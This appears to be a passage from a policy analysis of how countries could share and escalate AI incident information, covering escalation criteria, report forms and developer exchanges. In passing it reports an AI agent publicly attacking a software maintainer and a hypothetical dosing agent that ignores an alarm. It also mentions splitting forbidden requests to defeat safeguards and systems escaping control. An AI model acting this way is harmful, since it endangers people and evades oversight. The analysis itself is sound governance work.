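| 7. Permanent harm | Will damage that nobody can undo affect other countries? | Escalate |
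| 8. Near miss | Did someone narrowly avert severe harm from a fault that other systems may share? | Alert |

"Recent" means within about 30 days if the incidents involve the same model or component, 60 days if they involve similar uses or users, and 90 days if different models behaved in the same way.

The triggers for immediate escalation are the biggest change from existing law. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only once someone is hurt. Gomez and colleagues would escalate the theft immediately, because the time to act is short, the likely harm is severe and permanent, and no single party can see both the theft and its consequences.

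They define a fraction D to assess permanent harm. D is 0 if people can fully restore what existed before the incident and 1 if they can restore nothing. The official estimates D separately for stopping the harm, regaining control of the system, repairing the model and its data, and repairing society, for example by restoring public trust. At first, the official uses the worst value that fits the evidence. This follows an argument from environmental economics that caution has extra value when damage is permanent and better information is expected. The argument is sound, but the official only has to decide whether any of the harm is permanent, so a D of 0.01 gives the same answer as a D of 1.

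The criterion on spread needs a minimum level of harm. As written, it requires escalation whenever harm is confirmed in two countries, however slight. For example, officials would have to escalate a case in which a chatbot's recipe gave one person in France and another in Belgium a stomach ache.

### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten real incidents, and to variants in which they changed a detail such as the number of countries affected. Five of the real incidents met the criteria for escalation. In one, hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. In another, Russian military intelligence funded a campaign of AI-generated fake news. In a third, a network linked to Russian military intelligence ran more than 280 websites that planted disinformation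 for AI models to learn from. An audit found that ten major chatbots repeated the network's claims 33% of the time. The other two were Grok's sexual deepfakes and the psychological harm that some people suffer from using chatbots.

Two incidents led to alerts. In one, security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and found about 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, an AI agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

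The team discarded three incidents. The first was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed AI's role. The second was the Israeli army's reported use of AI to choose targets. The third was OpenAI's failure to warn the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker, in which AI was a possible way to detect the danger, not a cause of it.

These results are mostly sensible, but the test is weak evidence that the criteria work. The same team wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results, and had no independent answer to check them against. The team also worked from published accounts, whereas an official on duty would have only a few facts and a few hours. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten incidents cannot represent every kind of risk and that other assessors might judge them differently.

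The team did not always follow its own rules. It discarded the Israeli case because the system was military, although the framework excludes no systems. The case would otherwise have escalated, with an estimated severity of 5. The ricin case also seems inconsistent with the rule that an assessment stays open when the cause is in doubt. For Grok, the team writes in one passage that the combined harm was severe enough for escalation, and in another that no kind of harm reached level 4 and the case escalated only because it had spread across borders. Officials in 20 countries are likely to interpret the criteria differently too, since even the people who designed them read them in two ways.

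A better test would give officials in several countries the facts known on the first day of an incident and have them apply the criteria separately. Gomez and colleagues recommend this kind of exercise. It would mainly measure whether the officials reach the same conclusion, since a common threshold is useless if France and Japan apply it differently.

### Why current rules miss incidents

The comparison with existing laws is more convincing than the test, because anyone can check it against the legal texts. Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that cause authorities to miss incidents. The most serious pattern is waiting for confirmed harm, which the developer may never see.

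Laws also tend to assess incidents one at a time. A single deepfake might score 2 or 3 on the severity scale, but millions of them together could be far more serious. Assessing related cases together requires information from several developers and countries, and sometimes from outside the industry. Intelligence services, journalists and auditors linked the Russian incidents, in some cases months or years later, when the framework's 30-, 60- and 90-day windows would already have closed.

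Some legal definitions are too vague to use under time pressure. For example, the EU AI Act counts an infringement of "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" as a serious incident, but an engineer who finds a problem cannot test for that. Gomez and colleagues want regulators to agree in advance on measurable signs that such an infringement has probably occurred.

Finally, the laws are written for incidents with a beginning and an end. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors such as signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Many of them may have been ill before they used ChatGPT, so this is not a count of people it has harmed. But if ChatGPT does make some of them worse, the harm continues every week, and a rule based on single events would either require escalation indefinitely or never be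 triggered. Banks have a similar problem with continuous fraud, and they handle it by watching for losses above an agreed level. AI developers could watch for harm above an agreed level too, but they would first all have to measure the same thing. Anthropic, for example, measures how often conversations could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, which only partly overlaps with what OpenAI measures.

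### Too much chlorine

Suppose an American company sells an AI agent that controls chemical dosing at water treatment plants. After an update, the agent at a plant in Portugal ignores an alarm and adds far too much chlorine. An operator notices and takes manual control. Forty people get sore throats and recover within days. Plants in Spain and Chile run the same version.

The Portuguese official has the plant's log, so the cause is clear. None of the immediate triggers applies, because the company can switch the agent off. Chile had the same fault 20 days earlier and nobody was hurt. The official should therefore assess the two incidents together, but only if Chile has told Portugal about its incident. The harm is level 3 at most, which is too low to escalate.

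The result then depends on whether the harm is still spreading. The faulty update is still running in Spain, but nobody there is ill. An official who counts the running software as spreading harm will escalate, because only the American company or the Spanish plants can stop it. If the official counts only sick people, they will next consider whether any harm is permanent, find none, and issue an alert because the operator narrowly averted something much worse.

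Either result would get a warning to Spain, so the difference may not matter much here. A bigger problem is that the Portuguese official might not know which countries use the agent. The company knows, but the criteria do not require it to disclose this. Gomez and colleagues also do not specify which institution would receive an escalated incident or what it would have to do. Countries could arrange this in several ways.

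### A common report form

The OECD's common reporting framework is the most developed of these designs. Perset and colleagues based it on four existing tools, including a database of AI incidents and the OECD's portal for product recalls. Ten of the framework's 29 items appear in at least three of these tools, and the team added the other 19 to fill gaps. Anyone can fill in the form, including a victim or a researcher.

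The best argument for a common form is that countries are still building their reporting systems, and aligning them later would cost more. The main objection is that a report can be complete and still contain very little information. The seven compulsory items are a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The country, the developer, and the system's name and version are all optional. Portugal could therefore send a valid report about the chlorine that left Spain unable to tell whether its own plants were at risk. This is easy to fix because the framework lets each authority make more items compulsory. The version number should be the first one added.

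The European Commission took the OECD's common reporting framework into account when it drafted its template for serious incidents. The framework is non-binding, according to the OECD's own entry for it, *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents*. The OECD planned to test the form by opening its AI Incidents Monitor, which collected cases from the news media, to reports from the public.

### Exchange among developers

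In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about frontier risks. The first participants were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models or improving safeguards. The Forum designed the legal arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law.

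The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this kind of information sharing from incident reporting and incident response. Sharing is a continuous exchange in which participants learn from one another. Reporting is a one-way notice to an authority after a defined event, usually because the law requires it. Response is the urgent work of containing an incident and recovering from it. The distinction matters because, if telling a competitor about a weakness also created a duty to report it to a regulator, a company's lawyers would advise it to tell nobody. Similarly, a deadline that suits a first warning is too short for a reliable account of the cause, so if a law requires both at once, either the warning will be late or the explanation will be bad.

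The best argument for this design is that it gives information directly to engineers who can use it. Governments don't need to sign anything, and a developer can test its own model for a weakness on the day it hears of one. The Forum says the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at its members, but it gives no examples, so outsiders can't judge how much the agreement has achieved.

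The main objection is that non-members depend on the members' goodwill. The first participants did not include Chinese developers, xAI or regulators. The Frontier Model Forum says it is exploring ways to share with governments, but in slides from its talk at a US government workshop in May 2026, it said it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were a good occasion to use the agreement, since several members had employed the same testing contractor. It is not publicly known whether any member used it to warn the others.

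Security experts want this kind of exchange to include governments. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) draws on interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, who ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness among the priorities for AI security. One option in the paper is a dedicated AI information-sharing centre, like those banks use for cyberattacks. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to developers and was the contractor in several of the break-ins. The paper discloses this, and the conflict affects its advice on testing and audits more than its advice on sharing.

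### Exchange between government institutes

Several governments have set up institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, to test advanced models. In November 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya, the EU and five others launched an international network of these institutes. China was not among the founders. Members have since run joint tests of models, mostly to find out how to get comparable results.

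These institutes are well suited to exchanging incident information. Their staff can understand a transcript of an agent's actions, they are used to protecting developers' secrets, and most of them can't fine anyone, so a company has less to fear from them than from a regulator. But most can't demand logs and depend on developers' cooperation, so an institute that passes a company's secrets to another country without permission may not receive any more. The network's known work is about testing, and test methods are much less sensitive than the details of an accident.

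The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on public evidence up to the end of August. More than half had fairly stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies and standards. Only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and at most seven (fewer than 30%) had them for cross-border warnings and joint exercises. The conference is based in Beijing, and its writing group chose and graded the countries. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the assessment would have missed confidential arrangements.

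The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but published no arrangement for warning each other about incidents. It is unclear whether they have created one since, because an emergency channel could well be secret. Researchers have closer contacts than governments do. The World Internet Conference report, for example, had leaders from Beijing and Cambridge, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei contributed to it alongside Western organisations. Such contacts help experts agree on terms, but researchers cannot order companies to preserve their logs.

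Rival governments have agreed to report accidents to each other before. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, the United States and the Soviet Union both signed a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. A country must report when and where an accident happened and what radioactive material may cross the border, but it doesn't have to explain how its weapons work. A similar agreement for AI could cover stolen model weights and systems that their developers cannot stop. It would be harder to enforce, because radiation from Chernobyl set off detectors in Sweden, whereas a government that failed to report an escaped AI system might never be caught.

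### Compatible investigations

Countries could also keep their own laws but coordinate how they investigate incidents. *Physical AI* (2026), a Shanghai AI Laboratory study mostly about robots and other machines, proposes compatible investigation procedures, event records that investigators in other countries can read, cross-border safety notices, and limits on the exposure of sensitive information.

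This approach is appealing because governments do not have to agree on what should be legal. In the chlorine case, Portugal and Chile could use the same list of evidence to preserve, such as the agent's version, its instructions, every command it sent and the sensor readings. Each country could then decide for itself whether anyone had broken its laws, as the British and Australian privacy regulators did after investigating Clearview AI together.

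But compatible records are useful only if AI developers keep them, and no international standard specifies what they should keep. The procedures also don't compel a foreign company to hand over the records it has. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) goes further, proposing to standardise joint investigations and evidence collection on the model of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. That treaty has a working system for cooperation between police forces, and its members include the United States but not China, Russia or India. It is also designed for investigating crimes, and many AI accidents don't involve one. Both sets of ideas are still only proposals for frontier AI.

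### A standing international investigator

The most ambitious design is a permanent body that would investigate serious incidents itself. It would help countries such as Portugal and Chile, which have few people who could examine a frontier model. It would gain experience with each case and be more independent than the developer or the developer's government.

An international body investigating an AI incident would have difficulty getting access to evidence, because most frontier developers are in the United States or China, and neither government is likely to let foreign investigators read its companies' most sensitive files. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons faced a similar problem in Syria. In 2018 its members voted, over Russia's objections, to let it identify who had used chemical weapons there. The Syrian government refused to let the organisation's investigators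 in, but they were able to name those responsible using samples, witnesses and other evidence. But after an AI incident, there may be little evidence outside the developer's servers.

No such investigator exists for AI. The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but its job is to assess research. A list of experts whom countries could call on would be a more realistic start. The experts would work under the law of the country that invited them, so no country would have to give up any powers, and they could at least help that country ask the developer the right questions.

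### The case for sharing less

More sharing is not always better, although all of these designs assume it is. The most direct danger is a leak. Suppose each government that receives a dangerous document has a 2% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. With five recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. With 30 recipients, it is about 45%. Most of the 30 would gain little from the document, because they have no frontier developer and so can't repair the model.

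Legal exposure is a more ordinary problem but probably stops more disclosures. A developer that sends German officials a frank account of its mistakes may later see that account used against it in an American court. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that sharing information loses its value if companies fear it will put them at a competitive disadvantage.

National security is the strongest reason for sharing less. Three of the five incidents that escalated in the test involved operations linked to the Chinese or Russian state. If every government received a full report, the suspected culprit would learn how investigators had caught it. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted rated a strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI as even more important than sharing information. Governments that think this way will share with allies first and may never share some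 information with rivals.

Distrust also makes the information that does arrive less useful. If China told the United States that a Chinese model had escaped its developer's control, American officials would have to consider whether the message was true, incomplete or meant to make them pause their own work. Chinese officials would have the same doubts about an American warning. A false alarm could do harm, and after two or three, people might ignore a real one.

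These arguments are good reasons to restrict some information, but much weaker reasons to share nothing. Portugal can tell Spain to switch off a faulty agent without revealing anything useful to a terrorist or a foreign spy. Withholding a warning also mostly endangers people who have no say in the decision.

### What could countries share safely?

Tiered access would give each recipient only what it needs. After the chlorine incident, every country whose plants use the agent would get a short notice with the version number, the kind of failure and advice to switch to manual control. Investigators in countries with victims could see the logs in confidence. If the agent had failed because of a trick that attackers could repeat, only the people who had to fix the flaw would see the trick. This would make the most harmful leaks less likely. But somebody has to assign the tiers, and a company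 or government could call a document dangerous to avoid embarrassment. An outside reviewer with the right to see everything would make that harder.

Explaining what caused an incident without revealing the method behind it would suit officials better than other developers. If a model's safeguards failed when users split a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts, other developers would need the actual requests to test their own models. Developers could share those requests through an exchange such as the Frontier Model Forum's, while governments receive the general explanation. Governments could not check that explanation themselves, so they would have to trust it unless an institute that both sides trusted repeated the test and confirmed the result.

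Sharing only incident counts is safer still. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado suggest combining aggregated patterns from several developers. For example, ten companies could each report how many incidents of a certain kind they had seen that month without revealing any conversations. A sudden rise at all ten would be worth investigating, even though the counts alone would not show the cause.

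Protection from liability should cover the report but leave the underlying evidence available to courts. A company could then explain its mistake to a safety investigator without that explanation being used against it in court, and a victim could still demand the logs. Broader protection would be a mistake, because lawsuits sometimes uncover evidence that a company has failed to produce. This happened in the fatal Autopilot case in which Tesla said it could not find the crash data. The protection also has to apply where the developer is likely to be sued. A promise from Portugal doesn't bind a court in California, so for most frontier developers the United States would have to provide the protection.

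### Which design repairs which failure?

An incident can stay hidden because nobody reports it, investigators can't get the evidence, they can't agree on the cause, or their findings never reach other countries. Each design would address a different one of these problems.

| Design | Failure it would mainly repair | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation criteria | No transmission, when officials do not know whether to warn others | An initial report, and someone to receive the warning |
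| Common report form | No transmission, when countries cannot compare reports | A duty to send the form |
| Exchange among developers | No transmission between companies | A way to reach regulators and victims |
| Exchange between institutes | No agreed cause, if they can repeat each other's tests | Power to demand evidence |
| Compatible procedures and records | No access to usable evidence | A way to compel a foreign company |
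| International investigator | No agreed cause, when countries distrust one another | Permission to enter the developer's country |
| Limited protection from liability | No report, when companies fear lawsuits | A reason to report for companies that would rather stay silent |

Transmission is the main focus of three of the seven designs, more than any other failure, probably because it is the easiest to fix without giving anyone new powers. It is also worth fixing first. A shared form with a compulsory version number, a contact in each country who answers at night, and confidentiality agreements signed before an emergency would cost very little and would have been enough to warn Spain about the chlorine.

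They would not have helped if the plant in Portugal had kept quiet or the American company had refused to hand over its logs. Preventing those failures requires a legal duty to report dangerous events before anyone is hurt and a legal right to the evidence. The country where the developer is based can enforce both most easily. For most frontier models that is the United States or China, so Portugal's safety depends a good deal on laws its voters have no say in.
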